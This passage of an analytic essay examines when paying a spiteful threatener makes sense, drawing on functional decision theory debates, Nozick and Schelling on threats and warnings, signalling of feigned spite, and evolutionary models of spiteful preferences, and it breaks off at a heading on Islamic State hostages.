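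The table gives the cheapest version of each arrangement at several spite weights. The middle column assumes that Bob doesn't earn back what he pays, and the last uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Alice's spite weight | One payment, if she can bind herself | One payment that leaves her no reason to press | Payment each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | $94 | $1,667 | $10 |
| 0.2 | $1,250 | $7,500 | $139 |
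| 1 | $4,750 | $9,500 | $528 |
| 5 | $8,250 | $9,900 | $917 |
| 10 | $9,045 | $9,950 | $1,005 |

If Bob could rely on Alice's word, he would save $6,250 on a single payment at a spite weight of 0.2. If she can bind herself, some bargain exists however spiteful she is, because handing her all his money hurts Bob as much as the button would and also makes her richer. But as her spite grows, the price approaches everything he owns. Regular payments stop working once her spite weight is above 9.5, because the least she would accept is then more than the $1,000 a period Bob would be willing to pay.

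This all assumes that she enjoys any loss Bob suffers, including the payment itself. A sadist who cares only about his suffering may get nothing from seeing him poorer, beyond the money she receives. If she values the suffering she could cause at $3,000 and causing it costs her $500, she would accept $2,500 to hold back, and Bob would be glad to pay it. If she values it at $12,000, she would want $11,500, but Bob has only $10,000, so no contract can help them. No bargain exists once the suffering's value to the sadist, minus the execution cost, exceeds what the victim would pay. A poor victim reaches this point sooner than a rich one, however desperate both are to avoid the harm.

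The same condition applies to a group that wants publicity, except that the group values the attention an attack brings rather than the suffering. Besides money, a government may be able to offer such a group a platform without anyone getting hurt, and the group may prefer that to an attack, whereas a sadist would not accept any substitute that left out the suffering.

Even when a bargain is possible in principle, Bob needs a way to hold Alice to it. He could buy the button from her. If it is the only one and they swap it for the money simultaneously, neither has to trust the other afterwards. Paying a ransom can work this way, because releasing the hostage takes them out of the kidnapper's reach. Buying back a secret is harder, because the blackmailer may have kept a copy. Leppämäki's blackmailer cannot make a binding promise not to demand more, however much the victim has already paid.

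The law may even get in the way of a bargain. Under the doctrine of duress, courts refuse to enforce agreements made under coercion. *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Ben-Shahar and Bar-Gill, 2004) argues that this hurts the victim when the threat is credible, because the victim cannot make the binding commitment that an agreement requires. If Alice were willing to give up the button now in return for money next year, Bob could not give her a promise that a court would enforce. The paper applies its argument to disputes over changes to contracts, where the threat is usually to walk away from a deal. Enforcing payments to people who threaten to ruin strangers for pleasure would presumably also encourage more of them to demand money.

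Concern for its reputation can sometimes make a threatener keep its promise without a contract. After Bob has paid $1,000, ruining him is worth $1,300 to Alice. But if ruining him would teach Carol and others that paying her is useless, and she would lose more than $1,300 in payments from them, she has a reason to spare him. Cebul and colleagues argue that powerful states in particular need a reputation for restraint, because greater power makes their threats more credible and their assurances less so. In a nationally representative survey experiment, they asked Americans to imagine a dispute with China and varied both China's power and its record of restraint. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible, and a record of restraint made the assurances more credible.

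The experiment suggests that people consider assurance when deciding whether to give in, though respondents were imagining a dispute and had nothing at stake. It is weaker evidence on whether Bob would be right to trust Alice. If she has spared everyone who gave in, she may have no desire to harm people, or she may have wanted to keep the next victim willing to give in. In the second case, Bob is safe only while she expects future victims to hear how she treated him.

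### The robber who fears witnesses

Conceding can also fail when the threatener takes no pleasure in the harm. In Parfit's example "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, and says that otherwise he will shoot the owner's children one by one.

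Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the owner to hand over the gold. The family could describe the robber's car to the police, so there is a great risk that the robber will kill them all even if he gets the gold. Ignoring him would be irrational too, because he may well shoot one child to show that he will carry out his threat against the others.

The robber's spite weight may be zero, but he still gains from killing the family because the dead cannot identify him. Giving him the gold doesn't change that. The kidnapper discussed earlier had a similar reason to kill a hostage who could describe him, but in that model full payment by the hostage's family removed the danger. Here, the robber might be happy to leave the family alive if they could convince him that they would keep quiet, but they have every reason to call the police as soon as he drives away.

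Parfit's owner finds another way out by swallowing a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them, and when the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is less likely to believe that a man in this state would write down his car's number. Parfit uses the story to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

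The drug makes the threat useless for getting at the gold and makes the owner a poor witness. An ordinary policy of calm refusal would do only the first. Against a sadist the drug might not help in either way, since someone who came to hurt the children would not need the safe and would have no reason to mind being invited to hurt them.

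## Whether harm that would happen anyway counts as a threat

Spiteful Alice can make the same demand as ordinary Alice, in the same words, but she would ruin Bob even if he had no way of paying. When she tells him what she will do, she may just be describing truthfully what she wants. Some supporters of FDT conclude that she isn't threatening him, and that the advice never to give in to threats doesn't apply to her.

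Yudkowsky illustrates this view in *planecrash*, a fantasy novel he co-wrote. In the hero's home civilisation, a threat is harm that someone would announce only because the listener might respond. By this definition, a government that exiles murderers is not threatening anyone, because it wants murderers gone whether or not exile deters murder. A government that crucifies people for not paying taxes is threatening them, because it would gain nothing from the crucifixions if they scared nobody into paying.

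The hero, Keltham, lands in a world whose gods allow hell to torture many of the dead. He would rather destroy this world than let it continue as it is, and he acquires the means to do so. The gods never yield to extortion, but they negotiate with Keltham because his preference is real. One of the gods, Nethys, wants Keltham to succeed but does not want the world destroyed, so if Nethys brought about Keltham's success, the other gods would treat Keltham's demands as a threat from Nethys and refuse to negotiate.

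In the chapter *if your writing projects never fail, you're not trying impossible enough projects*, Keltham applies the same rule to a guess about how he landed in another world. He imagines that one superintelligence sent him for its own reasons, and that another, which wants all stories about people landing in other worlds to be romances, paid the first to add some romance. The second would not have paid if the first had sent him only to extract a payment.

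On this view, spiteful Alice is warning Bob, and if she offers to hold back for money, she is proposing a trade. With a spite weight of 0.2, she values his ruin at $1,500 and would give it up for $1,250. Bob may find the trade disgusting, but refusing it won't stop her from wanting to ruin him.

### Warnings and offers in Schelling and Nozick

In Schelling's example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them if he stayed, while telling him that you will shoot him is a threat. Schelling thought that warnings benefit both sides, because they help the listener avoid an outcome that neither side wants. That is only partly true of spiteful Alice, who may prefer a large payment to Bob's ruin but doesn't mind ruining him.

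Schelling also observed that people can defeat a threat by being impossible to reach. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. But someone who is about to receive a true warning wants to hear it. So Bob can ask whether he would be better off if Alice couldn't talk to him. He would be with ordinary Alice, because she would have no reason to press the button, but spiteful Alice would still make him lose his money, and he would have no chance to buy her off.

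Schelling remarked that if a threatener commits itself before telling the victim, its message is in effect a warning, because the commitment has already changed its incentives. For example, ordinary Alice could sign a contract that fines her $1,000 for failing to press the button, and then truthfully tell Bob that pressing it will be in her interest. To decide whether to refuse her, Bob has to know why she signed the contract, not just that her message is a warning.

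In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from warnings by the speaker's reasons. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes four cases in which an employer announces that the business will close if its workers vote for a union. If the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote, the announcement is a threat. It is also a threat if the employer doesn't care either way and makes the announcement to sway the vote. An employer who would prefer to close, and only wants the workers to know, is giving a warning. The disputed case is the employer who would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing the vote.

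The handout compares this employer to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. The teacher says so to make him work, but would fail him for bad work in any case. Nozick counts this as a warning, because the teacher doesn't fail students to make laziness less attractive. Critics may object that the distinction between warnings and threats is hard to maintain once the speaker is trying to change what the listener does. Spiteful Alice is in the employer's position, because she mentions the button to get money but would press it even if she hadn't mentioned it.

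Nozick's treatment of offers seems to imply a different verdict on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any threat has the same structure as an offer. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, we compare the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would normally go for the listener. "Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if it is what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating him.

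When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a world in which nobody beats him, so the owner is threatening him. Bob could likewise say that Alice is threatening him, even though she would have ruined him anyway. Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines differ, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree. But people can want others to do almost anything, so Gorr's proposal would need some limit on which preferences count. The handout calls Nozick's intuition about the slave weak, and favors using a morally neutral baseline and saying that some offers are immoral.

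These philosophers mostly want to know whether the victim acts freely and who is to blame. Bob needs the baseline of what would actually happen, because he wants to know whether refusing will save him. The slave owner may well be guilty of coercion, but if the slave refuses the task, the owner will still beat him as usual.

Schiller's *Is that a threat?* uses "threat" in a third way, to mean a statement of coming harm that the listener could do something to prevent. For example, a school bully on a dungeon tour makes a threat if he says he is taking you to the iron maiden after you refuse to give him your sandwich, because you could prevent the harm by handing it over. A torturer who said the same thing to frighten a prisoner centuries earlier would only be announcing a plan. By this standard, Alice threatens Bob as soon as she tells him what she wants in exchange for not harming him, whatever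 she would have done if she had made no demand. Schiller's account fits everyday speech better than Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't distinguish threateners who are deterred by refusal from those who aren't.

### Boulders

Some supporters of FDT explain their distinction with the example of a boulder rolling towards Bob's car. Bob should swerve, and nobody would accuse him of giving in. He should also swerve for a charging animal that is too simple to predict what drivers do. But if Bob gets out of the way of anything that will keep coming whatever he does, people who want the road to themselves have a reason to become like boulders, for example by disabling their brakes or training themselves never to think about what other drivers will do.

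FDT's answer depends on what set the boulder rolling. Rain and gravity would bring down just as many natural boulders if every driver refused to swerve, so Bob loses nothing by being known to swerve for them. If someone pushes boulders onto the road because drivers swerve, Bob's disposition to swerve is part of the cause. An FDT agent therefore swerves for a natural boulder but not for one that someone sent to make it swerve.

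Some supporters go further and say that Bob should hold his course even if the person on the hill never thought about him in particular, as long as that person expected some drivers to swerve. This is harder to justify by FDT's own reasoning. If the person acts on how drivers behave in general, Bob's refusal makes a difference only to the extent that other drivers reason as he does. If hardly any of them do, the boulder will come whether or not Bob is the sort of driver who swerves, so he should swerve.

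A threatener can also hide behind someone else who carries out the harm. Schelling mentions giving sadists the authority to punish as one way to make a threat believable. The sadist wants to do the harm, so it looks like harm that would happen anyway. But his employer hired him to frighten people into obeying, and would have no use for him if nobody obeyed.

Bob can apply this argument by asking whether the agent would want to harm him, and be able to, if nobody had ever expected victims to yield. If so, refusing has no deterrent value, and he should consider a trade on its merits. If not, he is facing a threat in the strict sense. Many ordinary demands are not threats by this test. For example, a landlord evicts tenants who don't pay because someone else would pay for the flat, and a tenant who ignored the notice on principle would just lose the flat.

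Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defends FDT with an example in which the right answer depends entirely on how a blackmailer chooses his targets. He demands $1 and threatens to reveal secrets otherwise, which would be as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000. If he blackmails only people he predicts will pay, and is wrong once in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) cases, FDT recommends refusing. If he blackmails everyone, and only one in a googol refuses, FDT recommends paying, even though the victim could get the same letter in both cases.

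### What "anyway" could mean

The test gives clear answers for ordinary Alice and for a born sadist. For the threateners in between, the answer depends on what "anyway" means. It could mean that Alice would press the button after a refusal, that she would press it if she couldn't make demands, or that she would press it in a world where victims never yield.

| Alice | Presses after Bob refuses? | Presses if she can't make demands? | Presses if everyone knows that victims never yield? |
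|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, but bound to follow through | Yes | No | No |
| Vengeful over the refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Ruins Bob so that Carol will pay | Yes | No | No |
| Threatens everyone without considering their response | Yes | No | Yes, while she can afford it |
| Spite weight above 0.05 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first question doesn't separate these cases, so Alice's sincerity after a refusal is poor evidence about whether a refusal policy could have stopped her. The third question comes closest to the boulder test. By that standard, the Alice who threatens everyone is a kind of natural boulder even though she has no spite, and so is Heighn's indiscriminate blackmailer.

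Vengeful Alice changes category once Bob has refused, because from then on she no longer cares whether he or anyone else will ever yield.

Her temper also raises the question of how far back the test should go. People may be quick to take revenge partly because their ancestors' enemies backed down when faced with someone vengeful. If so, a vengeful person has her preferences because somebody once yielded, and a literal reading of the test would class her with the driver who disabled the brakes. But nothing Bob does now can change what happened to his enemies' ancestors. He would do better to ask whether refusals like his still affect whether people develop such preferences or act on them.

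Another difficulty arises when a sadist will certainly hurt someone but chooses the victim by how that person is likely to respond. Suppose Alice has a spite weight of 0.2 and time to ruin one person a year. Ruining someone who has refused to pay is worth $1,500 to her. Taking $1,000 first and then ruining the victim is worth $2,500, because the victim still loses everything and she keeps the money. She therefore looks for people who are likely to pay.

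Alice would harm somebody anyway, but not necessarily Bob. Because he is known for refusing, she goes after Carol instead. If Carol and everyone else became refusers too, Alice would pick one of them and still ruin one person a year. Each new refuser makes an ordinary threatener's business less profitable, which helps the other potential victims. But Bob's reputation protects him from Alice only while there are easier victims around, and it would attract her if she enjoyed breaking stubborn people.

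Often Bob will not know where Alice's preferences came from. The gods in *planecrash* have ways of checking, but people mostly don't, and an ordinary threatener has an obvious reason to seem spiteful. Bob can still have some idea of how common spite is, so it is too simple to advise, as some supporters of FDT do, refusing whenever one knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. Suppose that a hundred people would threaten him if he were known to pay, that $1,000 would buy off any of them, and that refusal deters all except the spiteful ones. Paying everyone costs him $100,000, while refusing costs him $10,000 for each spiteful person, so refusing is worse if more than ten of them are spiteful. If the spiteful ones would ruin him even after he paid, refusing is again better.

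### Being punished for refusing

The boulder argument assumes that a spiteful threatener does the same harm whatever the victim's policy, but some threateners might seek out refusers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks what would happen if someone were "set to punish agents who use FDT" by giving them only bad options, while giving followers of causal decision theory great ones. An engineer who expected such an environment would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

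Schwarz replies to the claim that FDT agents do better by noting that some of them avoid blackmail others would face, but whether they come out ahead over a lifetime depends on whom they meet. Schwarz also thinks FDT's advice not to pay is absurd for someone who has already received the blackmail letter. If you can escape ruin by paying $1, and are certain nothing similar will ever happen to you again, of course you should pay. It doesn't matter that refusers seldom receive such letters, because at that point "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

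One reader replied in the comments that no decision theory can do anything about an environment that punishes agents for the theory they started with, so this hardly counts against FDT. Heighn makes a similar reply to another of Schwarz's cases, in which a man has to decide whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a follower of causal decision theory has none and is happier.

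Heighn objects that this punishes people for following FDT rather than for anything they decide, and that the reverse case is easy to build. If the father had followed causal decision theory, he would have had no children, so a son who followed the same theory would not exist to benefit from being childless. Heighn thinks a fair comparison would give father and son the same theory, and that the FDT family would then do better because it exists.

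Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" dilemmas, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent acts, or would act, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz answers that there is no independent way to separate fair dilemmas from unfair ones, and that the reading of "fair" on which FDT wins is tailored to FDT. In reply to the commenter, Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But Schwarz thinks a better test is to compare choices across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and causal decision theory generally wins by that test.

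Heighn's mirror case shows that one can invent an environment hostile to any theory, so an invented one is a poor reason to reject FDT. But if Bob really faces a hostile environment, it matters to him what provokes the hostility. If Alice hates FDT agents as such and ruins them whether they pay or refuse, Bob has no good choice, and only whoever designed him could have helped. If she instead hates people who are known to refuse, and ruins them without making any demand, the harm depends on Bob's disposition. Under FDT, he would weigh that harm against the ordinary threats his reputation prevents, and might conclude that he should become known as someone who pays. This second kind of environment is therefore more of a problem for a rule of never giving in than for FDT.

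Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of refusal without FDT by giving a causal decision theorist different desires. Suppose Donald has a guilty secret and is so proud that he would rather ruin himself and his blackmailer than pay her. He then prefers to refuse, and she has reason to leave him alone. But if an engineer gave Donald this pride to deter blackmailers, the blackmailer could apply the boulder test to him. He would not have this preference if nobody expected blackmailers to back off, so by the same logic she should ignore it and blackmail him anyway.

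DiGiovanni describes the general problem behind this standoff in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Being willing to refuse even after a threat has arrived, as FDT recommends, doesn't remove either side's incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other's. If Bob commits to refusing and Alice commits to carrying out her threat, both lose. Bob can use the boulder test to learn what kind of threatener he has met, but he can't use it to ensure that the threatener looked at his policy first.

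DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects only to some of the arguments for this view. One such argument is that agents who follow theories like FDT must eventually prosper because those theories maximise expected utility. DiGiovanni points out that each theory does this by its own method of calculation, which doesn't imply that its followers will end up with more resources. This supports Schwarz's point that success depends on the environment.

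### Sadists beyond reach

An acausal threat involves no contact between the parties and works only because each reasons about what the other would do. Suppose Alice lives so far from Bob that no signal can pass between them, but Bob cares about what happens where she lives and would hate anyone to be tortured there. Each works out that someone like the other probably exists. Alice might then decide to torture people unless those like Bob do something she wants.

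If torture only uses up the threatener's resources, refusal can work as it does against a threatener who is nearby. She concludes that Bob would not comply, so she doesn't bother. Bob is also safe if he never thinks about her, because a threat can't influence someone who is unaware of it, and she can work that out too.

A distant sadist tortures people because she wants them to suffer. She would do it even if Bob had never existed, so his refusal can't prevent it. The torture is terrible, but by the boulder test she isn't threatening Bob.

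Compliance could prevent the torture only if Alice predicted Bob's compliance, valued it more than the suffering she gives up, and held back because of it. Bob would have to know all this about a person he has never observed. When they were neighbours, he could buy the button from her, or pay in instalments and stop if she cheated. Now he can't check whether she has kept her side of the bargain, and she has no reputation among her other victims for him to consult. If she wants the suffering badly enough, he may have nothing she would accept in exchange.

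Bob would also need a reason to think that this Alice is more common than an opposite one, who would torture people because he complied. And if he is disposed to comply, ordinary distant threateners who would otherwise ignore him have a reason to threaten him. The possibility of appeasing a distant sadist is therefore a weak reason to comply. It still has a little weight, since two agents who could predict each other well enough might reach a real trade.

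The *planecrash* chapter suggests something else that might stop a distant sadist. Keltham speculates about powerful agents who have much more to lose than to gain from what happens elsewhere. Relative to how things usually are, the best arrangement of some piece of the world might be worth 1 to them and the worst might be worth −100. Such agents would have a strong reason to agree not to create what the others hate most, and to act against anyone who does. They might reach this agreement without contact, by each working out what the others would accept.

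Keltham's example is a creature that hates a certain kind of spiral. A stronger agent threatens it, and the creature properly refuses. The stronger agent turns out to have evolved to be hateful, and fills its surroundings with those spirals. The coalition's members don't care about spirals, but they step in because they expect other members to do the same for the things they do care about. The agreement could even protect people who are too simple to take part in it, as long as some members hate the same things those people do. Other powerful agents near a sadist might then protect Bob's neighbours in the universe from her, whether Bob refused or complied.

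This is a guess by Keltham, a character in a novel, and he says that it isn't a good theory. Another character, Carissa, doubts that most evolved creatures would care about everybody, and suspects that most powerful beings may care only about their own surroundings. If she is right, few of them would have reason to join such a coalition, but a sadist who tortured somebody nearby would also have fewer distant agents to upset.

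## Feigned spite and spite adopted to win concessions

The boulder test suggests a compromise in which Bob refuses everyone except threateners who truly enjoy harm, since refusal does not deter them. Suppose Alice has a spite weight of 0.1 and can make the bargain binding, perhaps by selling Bob the only button. Ruining Bob is worth $500 to her and getting $1,000 of his money is worth $1,100, so she would rather have the money. By paying her, Bob loses $1,000 instead of $10,000. But he has to recognise that she truly enjoys harm, and other people now have a reason to pretend to be like her or to become like her.

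### The price of a convincing act

Ordinary Alice wants $1,000 and has no intention of pressing the button. If Bob refuses, she walks away. Let a show of malice cost her *m* and convince Bob with probability *r*. Her expected gain from pretending is

1,000*r* − *m*.

If feigning spite always convinces Bob, an impostor will do it whenever it costs her less than the $1,000 concession. Bob's exception is therefore safe only if feigning spite costs more than that. If it convinces him six times in ten, it is worthwhile only if it costs less than $600.

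Alice may be able to use the same pretense on many people. If she spends $20,000 building a frightening reputation and it works on 50 victims, she spends $400 per victim. If 49 other people make the same exception as Bob, he would be wrong to conclude that nobody would spend $20,000 to get $1,000 out of him.

She can also feign more spite and demand more. An Alice with a spite weight of 1 would want at least $4,750 to spare Bob, so an impostor who passes for her can demand that much. The pretence would then have to cost more than $4,750 to deter the impostor.

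### Pooling and separation

Economists say that two types of people pool when they behave alike, and separate when a signal tells them apart. If ordinary and spiteful threateners make the same demand in the same way, Bob can't tell which type he faces and has to go by how common each is. As before, paying is better only if more than one demand in ten comes from a spiteful person. But once people know that he pays, more impostors will make demands, and the proportion from spiteful people will fall.

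In *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin proposes giving in at random, just rarely enough that the threatener doesn't benefit from making the threat. In Samin's version of the game of chicken, a driver who never swerves gets 5 if you swerve and loses 100 if you crash, while a fair arrangement would give each driver 2. You can swerve 97 percent of the time and still leave that driver worse off than under the fair arrangement. The method helps Bob less, because someone faking spite loses so little when he refuses. If faking it costs her $300 and always convinces him, he can pay at most three times in ten without making the pretense profitable, and a truly spiteful Alice would ruin him the other seven times.

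Bob would do better with a signal that only a spiteful person would send. Burning money does not work, because an impostor would burn more than a spiteful Alice. Being believed gets the impostor $1,000 instead of nothing, so she would burn up to $1,000. The Alice with a spite weight of 0.1 gets a payment worth $1,100 to her instead of a ruin worth $500, so she would burn at most $600. At a weight of 0.15, she would burn at most $150. The more she would enjoy ruining Bob, the less she gains from being believed. A signal that separates the two therefore has to cost her much less than it costs the impostor.

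Hurting people is such a signal. Ruining a stranger as rich as Bob costs Alice $500 whether she is spiteful or pretending, but a spiteful Alice gets $1,000 worth of enjoyment from it. If Bob pays only people who have already ruined three strangers, an impostor would have to spend $1,500 to get his $1,000. This protects Bob's money at the strangers' expense, and it fails if the same proof also convinces Carol, because the impostor then spends $1,500 to collect $2,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* guesses that harming people to advertise spite usually hurts the threatener's reputation, though a school bully may gain status from it. Bob could also learn for certain which type Alice is by refusing once, but if she is spiteful, he would lose everything.

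Some signals may be hard to fake because people don't control them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush can embarrass a liar, but that where people need to trust one another "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher". Frank's later book, *Passions Within Reason*, extends the idea to other emotions. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the argument that guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats however much they lose by it. Frank's book opens with some Hatfields massacring some McCoys, which Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes as irrational and self-defeating for the killers. On Frank's theory, such a temper can still benefit the person who has it, because people who know about it are careful not to provoke him.

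Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, raise the difficulty that if individuals benefit from being seen as a certain type, they should benefit even more from imitating that type while secretly pursuing their own interests. They add that deception is common among animals and plants.

*Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006) analyzes a game in which people read one another's tempers imperfectly. The first player can walk away, which leaves both with nothing, or trust the second. The second player can then cooperate, in which case each gets 1, or cheat, in which case he gets 2 and she loses 1. If he cheats, a vengeful first player punishes him, lowering her own payoff to do so. In a numerical example, she loses 2 to make him lose 4, he misreads her temper one time in ten, and each player does something unintended one time in twenty.

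The types can separate if between 0.2 and 13.6 percent of first players are vengeful. The vengeful ones then trust, the others walk away, and the second player cooperates only with people who look vengeful. If more than 75 percent are vengeful, the types pool, so all first players trust and the second player cooperates with all of them, including those who would never take revenge.

Neither arrangement lasts. When the types separate, vengeful players earn 0.42 on average and the others slightly less than zero, so vengefulness spreads. When they pool at the top, the others earn more than the vengeful players (0.86 against 0.76), because the vengeful players' reputation protects the others, who never bear the losses of taking revenge. In the long run, either vengefulness dies out or the two types coexist. Friedman and Singh note that someone who could imitate the vengeful type without being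 vengeful would do very well. They call this the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly that resembles the monarch, and regard it as unsolved for large populations in which anyone may meet anyone. The vengeful players in their model punish cheats rather than demand money, but the second player, like Bob, must decide how to treat a person who looks dangerous.

### Becoming spiteful on purpose

If Bob can read minds, ordinary Alice can't fool him by pretending to be spiteful. But she can still get his money by making herself spiteful, or by building or hiring a spiteful agent.

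She makes this choice with her current preferences, and she does not yet value Bob's ruin. If he pays, she gains $1,000. If he refuses, her spiteful successor presses the button, which she counts as a loss of $500. The stakes are the same as when she binds herself by contract, so adopting spite is also worthwhile only if Bob concedes more than one time in three. If the change itself costs her $250, he has to concede more than half the time. Bob's exception, a promise to pay anyone whose spite is real, makes a concession certain. His mind-reading only assures her that he will recognise her spite as real.

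Alice would want to choose her successor's preference carefully. With a general spite weight of 0.1, her successor would ruin people who never had a chance to pay, at a cost of $500 each, and would ruin Bob even after he had paid unless something prevented it. A weight between 0.05 and about 0.056 would protect Bob after he paid, but not the people who never had a chance to pay. A desire for revenge only on people who refuse would protect both.

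The new preference brings in money only if it changes how victims behave. Macé and colleagues doubt that other agents would respond much to a change in how spiteful an AI system is, because they may not know what determines its preferences or may have already made their own commitments. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* discusses a similar problem for a potential victim who changes her goals so that threats will target something harmless. The threatener may recognize that a change is fake, or may think a real one is fake. That victim is no worse off than before if she is not believed, but Alice loses $500 if her change is not believed, because her successor will press the button.

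Delegating is often easier than changing oneself. A commenter on Samin's essay gives the example of customer service staff who keep their jobs by giving aggrieved customers nothing and never passing complaints to their superiors. These employees are sincerely stubborn, and arguing with them is useless, but the company chose them for their stubbornness.

### Models in which spite pays

Economists have studied a less deliberate form of adoption called indirect evolution. In these models, people act on their preferences, but the preferences that spread are those whose owners end up with the most money, food or offspring.

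Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, compare players who care only about their own material payoff with players who also care how it compares with the average. In a broad range of symmetric games, the second group earns a higher material payoff, even though that payoff is all the first group cares about.

A market with two firms shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus the two firms' total output. An ordinary manager maximises the firm's profit, while a spiteful one maximises the firm's profit minus the rival's. (Koçkesen and colleagues instead use the ratio of the firm's profit to the average.) The spiteful manager produces 6 units whatever the rival does. An ordinary manager subtracts the rival's expected output from 12 and produces half the result.

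| Managers | Firm A's output | Firm B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A spiteful, and B knows it | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| A spiteful, but B thinks A is ordinary | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Both spiteful | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Firm A's spite raises its profit from 16 to 18 because Firm B sees the spite and cuts production. If B can't see it, A's profit falls to 12. If both firms hire spiteful managers, neither makes a profit.

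Koçkesen and colleagues also model an owner who writes the manager's contract before the firms compete. If the rival knows the terms, the owner always rewards relative profit to some extent. They set aside the objection that rivals often can't see such contracts.

Spite does not always win, even when others can see it. In an example from Koçkesen and colleagues, two players who both fight get 1 each, but if only one fights, that player gets 15 and the one who yields gets 5. When an ordinary opponent is going to fight, even a player who minds being behind prefers 5 to 1, and so yields.

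Whether spite pays in these models depends mainly on whether other people can observe it. Alger and Weibull's survey finds that when players know one another's preferences, pure self-interest is unstable in nearly all games. Spite tends to replace it in games like the two-firm market, where one player pushing harder makes the other want to back off. If one player's effort encourages the other's, altruism tends to replace it instead. Bullies who always fight can also coexist with self-interested people who recognise them and yield. In one of the survey's examples, the population is stable when ten people in thirteen are bullies.

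*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) shows that self-interest is stable in essentially any standard setting when preferences are hidden, populations are large, people meet at random and society divides into enough groups. Small populations are an exception, because a lone person who rejects unfair offers never has to deal with anyone like himself, while everyone else sometimes has to deal with him. Frank's argument also requires that others can observe a person's disposition, since the advantage of blushing comes from being known to blush.

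Two further results make the case for evolved spite weaker than the two-firm market suggests. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, find that when players can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. Alger and Weibull explain that newcomers could otherwise treat existing members as those members treat one another, cooperate among themselves, and do better. A population of firms whose spite left them all earning nothing would be vulnerable to such newcomers. Models that predict spite usually allow only a narrow range of preferences, such as more or less concern for one other player. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* also criticises the usual assumption that agents always play an equilibrium of the game defined by their own preferences. An agent that could commit directly to producing 6 units would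 not need spiteful preferences.

### Telling adopted spite from native spite

Bob's remaining option is to pay people who were spiteful to begin with and refuse those who became spiteful to get money. To tell which kind Alice is, he needs to know her history. Reading her mind may not be enough, because an adopted desire can feel the same as an original one, and she may have arranged to forget how she got hers.

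Bob might ask whether the threatener was hurting people before anyone paid her to stop, and whether she does it when nobody will find out. If she wants to hurt everyone who refuses and no one who pays, and the desire has no other drawbacks for her, he has reason to suspect she adopted it to win concessions. But people with such a desire are also the ones Bob can most safely pay, since a natural sadist is more likely to take his money and ruin him anyway. If he refused to deal with any of them, he would turn away some people who are naturally vengeful, and the bargains left to him would be harder to enforce.

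An imperfect check on where spite came from could still discourage adoption. If Bob mistakes an adopter for a native with probability *r* and otherwise refuses, Alice gains from adopting spite only when *r* is above one third, so he needs to catch more than two thirds of adopters. If Alice lost very little by pressing the button, he would have to catch nearly all of them. Alice also has to know about the check before she adopts spite, because afterwards she will ruin Bob if he refuses, whereas an impostor would leave.

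If Bob can't investigate origins, he has to treat both kinds alike. Refusing both removes the reason to adopt spite, but he then gives up his bargains with natives. With the Alice whose spite weight is 0.1, he loses $10,000 instead of $1,000, and she ends up $600 worse off by her own standards. Paying both is cheaper for him as long as he pays fewer than nine adopters and impostors for every native. But this policy doesn't keep the number below nine, and each payment that other people hear about is likely to raise it.

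Bob may be able to defend himself in ways that don't depend on where the threatener's desire came from. Samin suggests that if you can't tell real charging animals from agents that have turned themselves into them, you can sometimes put the animal to sleep. If Bob could disable the button, he would be safe from both a native and an adopter, and neither could win concessions by offering not to press it.

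## Recorded cases in which harm was part of the aim

Victims mostly have to infer what a coercer wants from how the coercer treats people who pay and people who don't. Harm seems to have been part of the aim when Islamic State killed Western hostages in 2014. It also seems to be part of the aim for some online networks that coerce young people, and for people who make destructive software disguised as ransomware. Only some of these coercers had anything to offer in return for compliance.

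### Islamic State's hostages

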